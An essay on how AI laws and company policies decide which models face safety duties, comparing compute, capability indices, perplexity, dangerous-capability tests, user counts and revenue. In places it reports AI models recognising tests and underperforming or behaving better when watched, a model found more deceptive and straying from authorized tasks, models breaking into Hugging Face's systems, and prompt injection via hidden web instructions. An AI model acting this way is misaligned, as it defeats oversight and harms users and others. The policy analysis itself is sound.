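NAVER is a South Korean internet company. OpenAI also promised new tests after any major algorithmic breakthrough.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), staff compared a model with the last one to have had a full assessment. The company had to do another full assessment if automated tests in risky fields showed a gain worth at least 4× in effective compute, or if six months of fine-tuning and other improvements had built up. Otherwise no further testing was required, though the official in charge of the policy could still order it. Anthropic counted fine-tuning progress in months because "we do not yet have a metric" for it.

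The time between tests depends on how fast effective compute grows. If a company's training runs grow 4× a year and its algorithms improve 3×, effective compute grows 12×. If its algorithms improve 10×, effective compute grows 40×.

| Step | Time between tests at 12× a year | Time between tests at 40× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 3.3 months | 2.3 months |
| 4× | 6.7 months | 4.5 months |
| 6× | 8.7 months | 5.8 months |

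This is the main attraction of such a step. When progress speeds up, tests become more frequent without anyone rewriting the policy.

But with steady growth, the time limits would often be reached before the steps. NAVER would reach its 6× step before its three-month limit only if performance grew more than sixfold every quarter, or about 1,300-fold a year. Anthropic would reach its 4× step before its six-month limit only if effective compute grew more than 16× a year. Real growth is uneven, and a company that starts training a much larger model may pass a step within weeks, so the steps were useful mostly as a safeguard against sudden jumps.

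The three largest companies have since stopped using increases in effective compute to decide when to test their models. Google DeepMind promised regular tests in its February 2025 revision, with extra ones for models that show an exceptional increase in capability. OpenAI's April 2025 revision applies to every frontier model the company plans to release, whatever the increase in compute. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) no longer has the chapter on capability assessment that contained the 4× step, and schedules public risk reports every three to six months instead.

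Anthropic's new policy explains why the company no longer promises to meet the strictest safety standards regardless of what its competitors do. This is the policy's biggest change, but it has nothing to do with how to measure progress. Anthropic also writes that it cannot yet specify which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a risk threshold, which makes any precise schedule harder to defend. The rise of reinforcement learning probably mattered too, because by 2025 a growing share of progress came from this kind of training, which Anthropic had no way to convert into effective compute.

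### Letting the threshold follow the frontier

A relative threshold avoids the need for a multiplier to correct for better algorithms. Heim and Koessler describe two versions, one set at the compute used to train the largest model so far and the other at a tenth of that. Either would rise automatically as companies trained larger models, though Heim and Koessler think regulators should still be able to change it.

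The EU AI Act already contains a relative standard. It defines high-impact capabilities as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Heim and Koessler take this to mean the most advanced models at any given time, because the law would have named a year if it meant the models of that year. On that reading, 10²⁵ FLOP only temporarily approximates a standard that changes over time, and the Commission should update the figure as the frontier advances.

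The best argument for a relative threshold is that it keeps the number of covered models manageable. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 will exceed 10²⁶ (90% intervals), with the number of new models above each threshold rising every year. By its median forecast, a threshold covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run would add a steady 14 to 16 models a year.

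The forecast for the 10²⁶ threshold now looks high. Epoch AI's May 2026 count of three known models would have to grow fifteenfold in about two and a half years to reach even the low end, and McCandlish's disclosure makes that less likely. Slower-than-expected growth in training runs would affect the steadier forecast for the relative threshold less, because that threshold would also rise more slowly.

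The United States briefly adopted a different kind of relative threshold. In January 2025 the Biden administration restricted exports of the weights of closed models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, but exempted those less powerful than the best open-weight model. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, before companies had to comply with most of it.

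The exemption made sense for an export control, because stopping a foreign buyer from getting a closed model achieves little if the buyer can download a better one for free. But the same reasoning doesn't work for most safety duties. If an open model can help someone make a biological weapon, a closed model with the same ability adds less danger than it would if the open model didn't exist, but its developer should still have to guard against misuse.

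The basic objection to relative thresholds is that they stop covering models that are still dangerous. Suppose the largest training run so far used 10²⁷ FLOP, and the law covers any model trained with at least a tenth as much. The threshold is then 10²⁶ FLOP. If the largest runs grow 4× a year, the threshold rises to 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP after two years, and a new model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP falls far below it. But if algorithms have also become 3× more efficient each year, that model is as capable as one trained with 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP two years earlier, which the law would have covered.

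A relative compute threshold therefore makes the problem of better algorithms worse for any fixed danger. Society may have adapted by then, and Heim and Koessler list adaptation among the reasons to raise a threshold over time. But a relative threshold would rise even if society had not adapted, and defences against biological weapons in particular may take much longer than two years to build.

One company can also change its competitors' legal duties by training an enormous model with wasteful methods. The threshold would rise sharply, and the law may suddenly stop covering the competitors' models. The regulator could prevent this by keeping every model covered once the law has applied to it, but new models of the same strength would still be exempt. The regulator would also need to know how much compute the largest model took, which its developer may not want to reveal.

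### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Another possibility is to measure capability directly instead of adjusting compute. The best-known general scale is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. It uses item response theory, a method examiners use to compare students who sat different exams.

Each benchmark gets a difficulty D and a slope a, which says how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. Each model gets a capability score θ. The model's expected result on the benchmark is

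result = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − D)))

A computer then searches for the values that best fit all the known results at once. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, a model with a score of 140 should get 27% of the questions right, a model at 150 should get 50%, one at 160 should get 73%, and one at 190 should get 98%. Very strong models therefore get nearly the same result on this benchmark, so Epoch has to add harder benchmarks to distinguish them.

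*Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that the method can score a model from any subset of the benchmarks. The scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary, and Epoch fixed them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A rise from 150 to 160 therefore doesn't mean the same increase in danger as a rise from 160 to 170.

Like other tests, the index has the great advantage of including the effects of better algorithms, distillation and reinforcement learning. But it averages over many subjects, and a law usually concerns only a few. A model that was excellent at virology and mediocre at everything else could have a modest score.

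The scores are also too uncertain for a precise legal threshold. In one Epoch AI table, GPT-5.4 Pro scores 158.55, with an interval from 156.10 to 161.24. Claude Fable 5, released three months later, scores 162.48, but its interval starts at 159.33, so the two intervals overlap. Scores also vary with the details of the calculation. Gemini 3 Pro scores 153.06 in the same table and 153.99 in another Epoch AI table. If a legal duty began at 153.5, Google's obligations would depend on which table the regulator used.

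Anthropic calculates its own version of the index, mostly from benchmarks it keeps private. The reference page *Epoch AI* says that this version covers about 300 models, but that too few tests link the private and public data for the scores to be directly comparable with Epoch's. *Seth Lifland's Shortform* (Lifland, 2026) notes that Claude Fable 5.2 scores 179.4 on Anthropic's version and an unreleased model scores 186.3. Outsiders can't score the unreleased model without the company's help, and it may be the one a regulator most needs to know about.

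### Perplexity

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued that developers should use a simpler measure, perplexity, to compare their models and set shared safety standards. Anthropic published its own figures on 4 December.

Perplexity is another way to express a model's loss after pre-training. A tester calculates −ln p for each token in text the model hasn't seen, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. The average is the loss, or log-perplexity, and e raised to that power is the perplexity. A model that always gave the correct token a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time.

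A limit on loss accounts for better algorithms without a base year or multiplier, because a developer that finds a more efficient way to train gets a lower loss for the same compute. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.7. The proposal is that developers agree on limits and don't cross them until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Davidmanheim (2026) quotes it at length in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*.

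*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) explains that OpenAI's figures cover 13 models and use held-out data from the company's own code. Anthropic's figures run from Claude 1 to its most capable internal model and also use its own data. According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), people can compare the shapes of the two curves but not their heights.

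The way a model divides text into tokens also affects the result. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 90. The first divides the passage into 100 tokens, so its average loss per token is 0.90. The second divides it into 130, so its average is 0.69, which is inside Pachocki's danger zone. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its models would look closer to any common limit. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would fix this part of the problem.

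The more serious weakness is that loss is measured before reinforcement learning. In a reply to Pachocki, Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool but saw several drawbacks to using it as a limit. The main evidence came from OpenAI's own models, which Kaplan scored on Anthropic's version of the index. Faisal reports the scores.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
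| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was much more capable. Similarly, three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scores of 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that a low loss shows a model is at least fairly capable, but a high loss doesn't show that it isn't. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A rule based on perplexity would have recorded almost no progress then.

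Such a limit could also push companies towards smaller pre-trained models with heavier reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be harder to make safe.

### Could a legal duty rest on either?

A company could evade a perplexity limit by making its model look worse than it is. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It gives every token containing a Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. This example suggests that Heim and Koessler were too optimistic in 2024 when they rated loss as hard to circumvent.

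Auditors would easily spot a missing letter. They could read the training code and data, or briefly retrain the model to see whether its loss suddenly improved. But some cases would be hard to judge. A company might have good reasons to train its model to predict several tokens at once, and this could raise its measured loss without making it less capable.

Larsen and colleagues still favour a limit, as long as a reasonable third party applies it. They think that party could easily assemble a common test text, and that companies could correct the standard as problems appeared. They worry more that companies would keep discovering better algorithms while the limit was in force. If someone stole those methods, or the limit ended, capabilities could jump.

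Their argument concerns an agreement to slow down, where a rough limit may be better than none, but a law has to hold up when a company disputes its figure. To meet that standard, perplexity would need a single test text that developers had never seen, a rule for counting characters and an auditor with access to the model. It could then support a modest duty, such as notifying the regulator before reinforcement learning begins. Developers can forecast loss from smaller runs, so they would usually know in advance that the duty would apply. A regulator couldn't use a high loss to exempt a model, because o3 would have qualified for the exemption.

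The index is a better guide to the finished model, and Faisal reports that Kaplan prefers a measure of this kind, alongside others. But a law could not simply adopt a number that a private organisation recalculates whenever it adds a benchmark. The regulator would have to fix the set of tests and the method for a given period, and run the tests itself or send in an auditor. It would also need a rule for uncertain scores, such as covering any model whose interval reached above the line, though this would include some models that were probably below it. With a line at 157, that rule would cover GPT-5.2 Pro, which scores 155.07 with an interval extending to 157.24.

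## Can duties be tied to what a model shows in tests?

Regulators can't tell from a general capability index whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon. Tests for particular dangers give better evidence, and AI companies have used them since 2023 to decide which safeguards a model needs. In June 2026 the American government also chose a test, rather than training compute, to decide which models it reviews before release.

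### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment is a promise to add safeguards if a model turns out to have a dangerous ability. The developer describes the ability in advance (the capability threshold), tests each new model for it, and names the safeguards that will follow.

A typical threshold, from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), covers models that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. Testing this directly would be a crime, so testers check parts of the task, such as whether a model can answer questions about laboratory methods or help a beginner write a better plan. Someone then has to judge whether the results show that the model meets the threshold.

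A company writing its policy in 2023 could make these commitments without knowing how much compute a dangerous model would take or when one would arrive. It only had to decide how it would respond to one. The commitments also apply to distilled models.

Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Laws in California, New York and the EU now require large developers to publish a framework, though in California each company chooses its own capability thresholds.

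### How ASL-3 came into force

Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). All its models were at ASL-2 until May 2025, when it was preparing to release Claude Opus 4.

According to the Opus 4 system card, Anthropic ran a trial in which people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, while those who also had a version of Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63%. Anthropic had ruled out that any earlier model had crossed the threshold. It announced that it could no longer do so for Opus 4, though it hadn't concluded that the model had crossed it, and released the model under ASL-3 on 22 May.

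ASL-3 was meant to stop attackers with fairly modest resources. Anthropic added classifiers, separate programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material. Trusted users with a legitimate need could get exemptions. The company also paid outsiders to report ways around the classifiers, and tightened security to make the model's weights harder to steal.

Eight days before the release, Anthropic had narrowed the security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state. Anthropic reasoned that the danger came from many people getting access to an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to happen through a trick that defeated the classifiers than through theft. That may be right, but the change shows that when a model is close to a threshold, a company can change the safeguards the threshold triggers as well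 as the threshold itself.

The commitment still did much of what its supporters hoped. In a review of the policy's record, Anthropic (2026) reports that the prospect of ASL-3 pushed it to build better classifiers, and that the safeguards were feasible at a reasonable cost.

### Why Anthropic gave up fixed levels

The evidence about biology didn't become clearer after May 2025. Anthropic's models came to pass most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high. The company supported a long study in a laboratory, and the results were ambiguous. More powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

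Anthropic calls this the "zone of ambiguity". It had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but saying "we can't rule it out" persuaded few people.

The planned safeguards for higher levels were also much harder to achieve. Anthropic cites a finding by the research organization RAND that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". Williams and Freund point out that this gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold if doing so meant very costly safeguards or even a pause.

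Version 3 of the policy, published in February 2026, still describes dangerous abilities, but it no longer attaches a fixed list of controls to each future level. For models that could help novices make weapons, it recommends that developers give a "strong argument" that small groups won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Developers can base this argument on tests, security, monitoring or anything else relevant. Anthropic promises to keep safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3, but treats the more demanding standards as recommendations for the whole industry.

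The company makes its case in public risk reports, which cover what its models can do, how they might cause harm, what safeguards are in place and how much risk remains. The reports include some models that only its own staff use. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, the August 2026 report is 186 pages long and covers biological and chemical weapons, automated research, and misalignment, meaning the risk that a model pursues harmful aims of its own.

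A report that argues its case can take into account evidence that doesn't fit a pass mark. But it is much harder for an outsider to show that a company broke a promise to argue well than that it skipped a required safeguard.

### Critics of the change

Many critics thought Anthropic had broken its word when version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the original commitment to pause if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, as saying that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Habryka also thought that the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that the company should still be held to account.

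Groups such as METR built evaluations partly so that the results could trigger a slowdown. Mowshowitz argues that these results don't commit a company to anything if it rewrites the consequences when its models get close to triggering them.

The old policy allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. Sam Bowman, a researcher at the company, defended the new version, arguing that Anthropic had misjudged how willing governments and competitors would be to cooperate, and that the new commitments offered more transparency that outsiders could verify.

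Williams and Freund, who write for the research organization GovAI, were fairly negative about Anthropic's policy at first but became more positive. They prefer an honest policy to a promise that Anthropic wouldn't keep, and they value the reports on internal models. But they worry that other companies will weaken their commitments without becoming more open, and that Anthropic is still "grading its own homework".

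Better tests would fix only one of the two separate problems that led to version 3. A decisive biology test would have ended the ambiguity, but it wouldn't have made Anthropic willing to stop while its competitors carried on. Only a rule that binds both Anthropic and its competitors could solve that second problem.

### OpenAI's Astra models

In a similar case in August 2026, OpenAI said after internal tests that it could not rule out that its upcoming model GPT-6 Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities, the highest category in its framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company expanded its testing and paused internal activities that didn't meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that it paused some work on models later that month.

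By the time the model came out on 3 September, OpenAI had concluded that it met the highest threshold. With the right tools and access, it could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company significantly strengthened its protections before the release. Crossing the threshold therefore changed the conditions of release but didn't prevent it.

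A few weeks later, OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported on 28 September. These tests examine how a model behaves rather than what it can do. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to authorized tasks.

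This is good evidence that test results can stop a release even when a company is under heavy commercial pressure. But OpenAI set the standard and judged the result, so it could have decided to go ahead with the release.

### Washington chooses a classified test

President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 moved federal policy from compute to tests. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) says agencies must develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking, and set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials.

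The order contains no compute threshold, so a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP could be covered if it was good enough at hacking, while a much larger model that was poor at it could be left out. But the test covers only one danger, so a model that was excellent at biology and mediocre at hacking wouldn't be covered.

Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out using this section to create a mandatory licence. Developers can ask whether a model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, and help choose those partners.

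The arrangement soon looked less voluntary. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which made them unavailable to the public for nineteen days. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to licensing without a law. The think tank often criticizes the administration, but it accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

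The administration finished the framework by its August deadline but decided not to publish it. It showed the text to selected companies at a meeting on 4 August. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the companies couldn't photograph or scan it, so they had to rely largely on memory.

Some of the framework's contents leaked. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) on the August meeting reports that a covered model must be closed, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but that the framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Excluding open models is a serious gap in a pre-release review because, unlike a closed model, an open one can't be withdrawn once people have downloaded it.

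### What secrecy gains and costs

There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. If developers knew the test questions, they could train a model on the answers, or train it to fail the test. The NSA may also want to test models against real weaknesses in software, and publishing them would help attackers.

These reasons apply to the questions and methods, not to the rule itself. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, cites export controls as a precedent. For decades the government published the encryption strength or chip performance at which its controls applied but kept its assessment methods classified. It could also publish the hacking abilities that would bring a model under the rule.

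Without one, a developer can't predict whether its model will be covered. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the government will share its assessments only "as appropriate", and that the order sets no deadline for telling a developer whether its model is covered. A developer that disagrees with an assessment has little to base a challenge on, because it may not know the standard or the evidence.

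Companies that were not included in the preview know even less. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 25 organizations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. They argued that secrecy favours the largest companies, because the preview mostly left out smaller and open-source developers.

The public can't tell whether the test is hard enough, or whether officials apply it equally to companies they like and dislike. A columnist for Semafor compares this to approving drugs by a secret method, but suspects that the government doesn't yet have much of a method. If so, publishing the method would at least let outside researchers help improve it.

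The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the text. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration declined to hand over key documents despite an agreement in September. De Mooy asks, at a minimum, for yearly figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long it took and what it decided. Her minimum also includes prompt notice of any restriction, but she doesn't ask for the test questions.

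### Testing a model that already exists

A developer can test a model only after at least some training. By then someone could steal the weights, and staff may already be using the model. OpenAI paused internal work on GPT-6 Astra in response to a danger that already existed inside the company.

The best answer is to leave a safety margin. Anthropic's 2023 policy used a 6× buffer in effective compute, so that tests would give warning well before a model became dangerous. If a model was at least a factor of 6 below the danger level, the next model tested, after a 4× increase in effective compute, would still be at least a factor of 1.5 below it.

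Anthropic dropped the fixed buffer in October 2024 because the science wasn't good enough to set its size. A model could also cross the whole buffer between two tests if an ability appeared suddenly. Developers can reduce this risk by testing unfinished versions during training and by securing the weights from the start of any training run above a compute threshold.

### Getting the best out of a model

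A model's score depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out its best performance. A model may fail a test because it lacks a tool, gets poor instructions, refuses to help, or has too few tokens to finish. An attacker who fixes these problems may get a much better result than the tester did.

This makes a success more conclusive than a failure. One clear success shows that a model can do a task, but a failure shows only that it didn't do it in that test. If a model fails all 20 attempts at a task, and the attempts are independent, its true success rate could still be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence). Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 failures in a row. These limits account only for chance, and the model might succeed more often with better elicitation.

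Anthropic's first policy dealt with the problem by requiring the company to spend 1% of a model's compute on elicitation. Anthropic later replaced the figure with a duty to match the effort it would expect from real attackers, because new methods kept making specific instructions out of date. The new standard is better but harder to check. Outside testers help most with checking, especially if they get enough time to improve their methods and a version of the model that doesn't refuse dangerous requests. A regulator could also require new tests when someone finds a much better way to use an old model.

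### Models that recognise tests

Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and may then perform below their ability on tests of dangerous abilities or behave better than usual on alignment tests. The second problem is probably harder to fix, because better elicitation can reveal a hidden ability, but more good behaviour in tests doesn't show how the model behaves elsewhere.

Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that it cannot guarantee low risk from misalignment, partly because AI "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing". It requires outside reviewers to know how such tests can mislead.

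Developers can compare test results with records of what a model does in real work. They can also limit the model's access, so that safety doesn't depend on the test being right. A legal duty should therefore give more weight to a bad alignment result than to a good one. OpenAI had reason to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra after a bad result, but a good score alone wouldn't have shown that the model was safe.

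### Benchmarks that wear out

A fixed benchmark can go from too hard to too easy within a year. ARC-AGI-3 tests reasoning in unfamiliar environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, the leading models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a setup adapted for the company's models and 70.3% on the standard one. If a duty had started at a score of 80%, whether it applied to Astra would have depended on which setup was used.

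Magic, an American start-up that builds coding models, tied its 2024 safety policy to a benchmark of this kind. It chose a score above 50% on LiveCodeBench, a collection of competition programming problems, as a sign of advanced ability. Once its models passed that threshold, Magic would adopt a full set of tests for dangerous capabilities before much further development or any public release. About six months later, DeepSeek reported scores above the threshold for both R1 (65.9%) and a small, freely available 32-billion-parameter model distilled from it (57.2%).

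Magic's policy still had some use. The score triggered only further testing, so reaching the threshold early would have put little burden on the company. The score would have been a much worse trigger for halting development, because performance on programming puzzles is weak evidence of whether a model can cause a catastrophe.

The usual remedy for benchmarks becoming too easy is to define the threshold by the danger and let testers replace the benchmark. Anthropic did this in 2024, after finding that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve them in advance. Under this approach, companies can't know years ahead exactly which tests their models will face. A regulator could make this more predictable by publishing sample tasks and fixing the tests for a few months at a time.

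### Who does the testing

Developers usually run the tests that decide their own duties, and they have a financial interest in the results. But they also know their models best and can test them earliest, so regulators can't simply leave them out of the testing.

Outside review is becoming more common. METR reviewed *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), a trial run for the later risk reports. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the AI agents they use internally. METR (2026) also reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report and expected the company to change the public version as a result.

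METR's October 2026 review shows how much a second opinion can add. Anthropic's report had argued that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that this was true, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, rather than because of their safeguards or alignment training. METR judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Based on examples missing from the public version, METR also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

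Anthropic's report concluded that the risk was low, but only the review added that this conclusion may not hold for more capable models. Yet Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review only if a report covers a model that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research and the public version leaves out information important for judging the risk. The company can choose to do more, and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of its board, can ask for a review. A law could make such reviews routine, as Illinois has done with its yearly audits.

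### When the tests are inconclusive

A rule that ties duties to test results needs a default for unclear results. If a duty applies only when tests prove that a model is dangerous, developers gain from weak tests. They have a reason to test well if the duty applies unless they show that the model is safe. Anthropic took this latter approach when it put Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 safeguards.

Unclear test results may become normal, as they have in biology. The default for unclear results would then decide most cases, and the test would no longer separate dangerous models from harmless ones.

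Doubt alone can justify fairly cheap safeguards such as classifiers and better security. It is harder for doubt alone to justify a long ban on release, though for the worst dangers a short delay for further tests may be justified. The stricter the duty, the more it matters who decides that the evidence is good enough. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the official in charge of the policy decide, but the company recommends that third parties should eventually do so for the whole industry.

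## Should duties depend on how widely a model is used or how large its developer is?

Tests measure what a model can do, but the harm it causes also depends on how many people rely on it and how carefully its developer runs the company. Two other measures are meant to reflect this. Deployment scale is the number of users or business customers a model has, or the amount of computation its developer uses to serve them. Developer size usually means a company's revenue or its spending on AI research.

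How widely a model is used and how large its developer is are different measures, though they are easy to confuse because the biggest companies tend to have the most popular models. A start-up could give a chatbot away to 50 million people and earn almost nothing, while a trading firm could spend billions on a model that only its own staff use.

### How the EU counts users

Under the EU AI Act, wide use is one reason the European Commission can give for designating a model as posing systemic risk when it was trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP. Annex XIII lists seven criteria for the Commission to consider. Five describe the model itself, including its size, training data and benchmark results. The other two are its reach in the EU market and its number of registered end-users.

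The annex presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once its developer has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Any popular commercial model would pass this threshold, since the EU has tens of millions of businesses. But passing it settles only one of the seven criteria, and the Commission still has to decide whether to designate the model. The annex gives no figure for end-users.

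Wide use alone may not be enough for a model to be designated. The Commission can designate a model whose "impact" is equivalent to that of the most capable ones, but the Act defines systemic risk as specific to "high-impact capabilities". The developer of a popular but mediocre model could use that definition to contest a designation.

The EU's Digital Services Act uses a simpler test, which puts extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. ChatGPT is the first AI chatbot to come under the law, according to *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules* (Schumacher, 2026). OpenAI must now assess and reduce risks such as illegal content and harm to minors or users' mental health. It must also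 undergo independent audits and give outside researchers access to data, according to *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026).

ChatGPT's search function had 159.1 million monthly users, more than three times the threshold. It was harder to decide which parts of ChatGPT the duties should cover, because most people use it mainly to chat, often without searching the web. According to Stan (2026), *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, the designation covers only the part that retrieves information. Vermeulen and Lemoine think OpenAI may still have to assess the chat function as a "related system", though this remains unsettled.

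User thresholds also take effect late. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, but these duties start in January 2027. Uncertainty over whether ChatGPT was a search engine caused part of the delay, but any service needs time to attract 45 million people.

### Harms that need many users and harms that need one

Some harms grow roughly in line with use. If a chatbot makes one person in a thousand emotionally dependent on it, ten times as many users means about ten times as many cases. A chatbot that nudges voters towards one party affects an election far more if half the country uses it.

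Correlated failure, in which many organizations fail at once for the same reason, can do more harm than one would expect from the number of users. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) imagine an AI system that handles billions of dollars of commerce a day for hundreds of millions of users. An attacker might trick the system into acting against its users by hiding instructions on web pages. This could disrupt businesses across the economy even if the model could not help build weapons. If nearly everyone relied on the same model, few would have a working substitute.

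Catastrophic misuse needs only one user. Suppose one person in a million has both the desire and the skill to cause a catastrophe with a model's help. The chance that at least one of n users is such a person is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ

If one user in a million wants to build weapons, the chance that a model has at least one such user is 1% at 10,000 users and 63% at a million. At 45 million users there would be about 45 such people, so a duty that started there would come far too late. The danger probably arrives even sooner, because people who want to build weapons will look for a model that can help. A model with few users could also be dangerous if its weights were stolen, since a thief needs only one copy.

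A model can also do harm without any outside users. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, quotes OpenAI's finding that an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the incident". A threshold based on the number of users would have exempted that model.

### Revenue and spending tests

California's SB 53 puts its heavier duties on frontier developers with gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. DLA Piper (2025) notes that the total includes affiliates' revenue, so a large company can't avoid these duties by moving its AI work into a small subsidiary. CSIS finds the same threshold in New York's final RAISE Act and in a Massachusetts bill.

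The figure came partly from political bargaining. According to the California Assembly's analysis of SB 53, legislators raised it from $100 million in response to opponents' concerns. It is a reasonable guide to which companies can afford compliance staff, but it does little to identify dangerous models.

*More on SB 53* points out that the test counts all of a company's revenue, including revenue unrelated to AI. A supermarket chain that trained a large enough model would have the heavier duties because of its grocery sales, while a specialist AI company with $400 million in revenue would not. The test also uses the previous year's revenue, which causes a delay. A start-up could raise $2 billion in January 2027, release a leading model that summer and earn $600 million by December, but it would not count as a large developer until January 2028.

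The Great American AI Act, a federal discussion draft, would have placed frontier duties only on developers with at least $50 million in revenue. The state laws have no such minimum, as the Future of Privacy Forum points out, so the draft would have exempted some start-ups that California covers.

Michigan's HB 4668, which is still a bill, would use spending instead. It would cover a developer that has spent over $5 million on computing for a single model and over $100 million in total in the past 12 months, according to BillTrack50. CSIS thinks the bill's sponsors had DeepSeek-R1 in mind. That model reportedly cost only $6 million, but the experiments that led to it seem to have cost much more.

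Spending is a better sign than revenue of how hard a company is trying to build advanced AI, and a rule based on spending doesn't exempt a well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell. But the cost of a single model is easy to understate. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that developers could hide much of their work if the rules ignored discarded branches and repeated computation. A company that spent $20 million on a model might leave out its discarded attempts and report only $4 million, below Michigan's first threshold. A company's total yearly spending is harder to manipulate because it doesn't depend on which model the money went to.

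### The case for regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that laws on advanced AI should mainly cover large developers, whatever models they build. Their sample law covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development last year or plans to do so this year. Including planned spending avoids the delay in California's revenue test.

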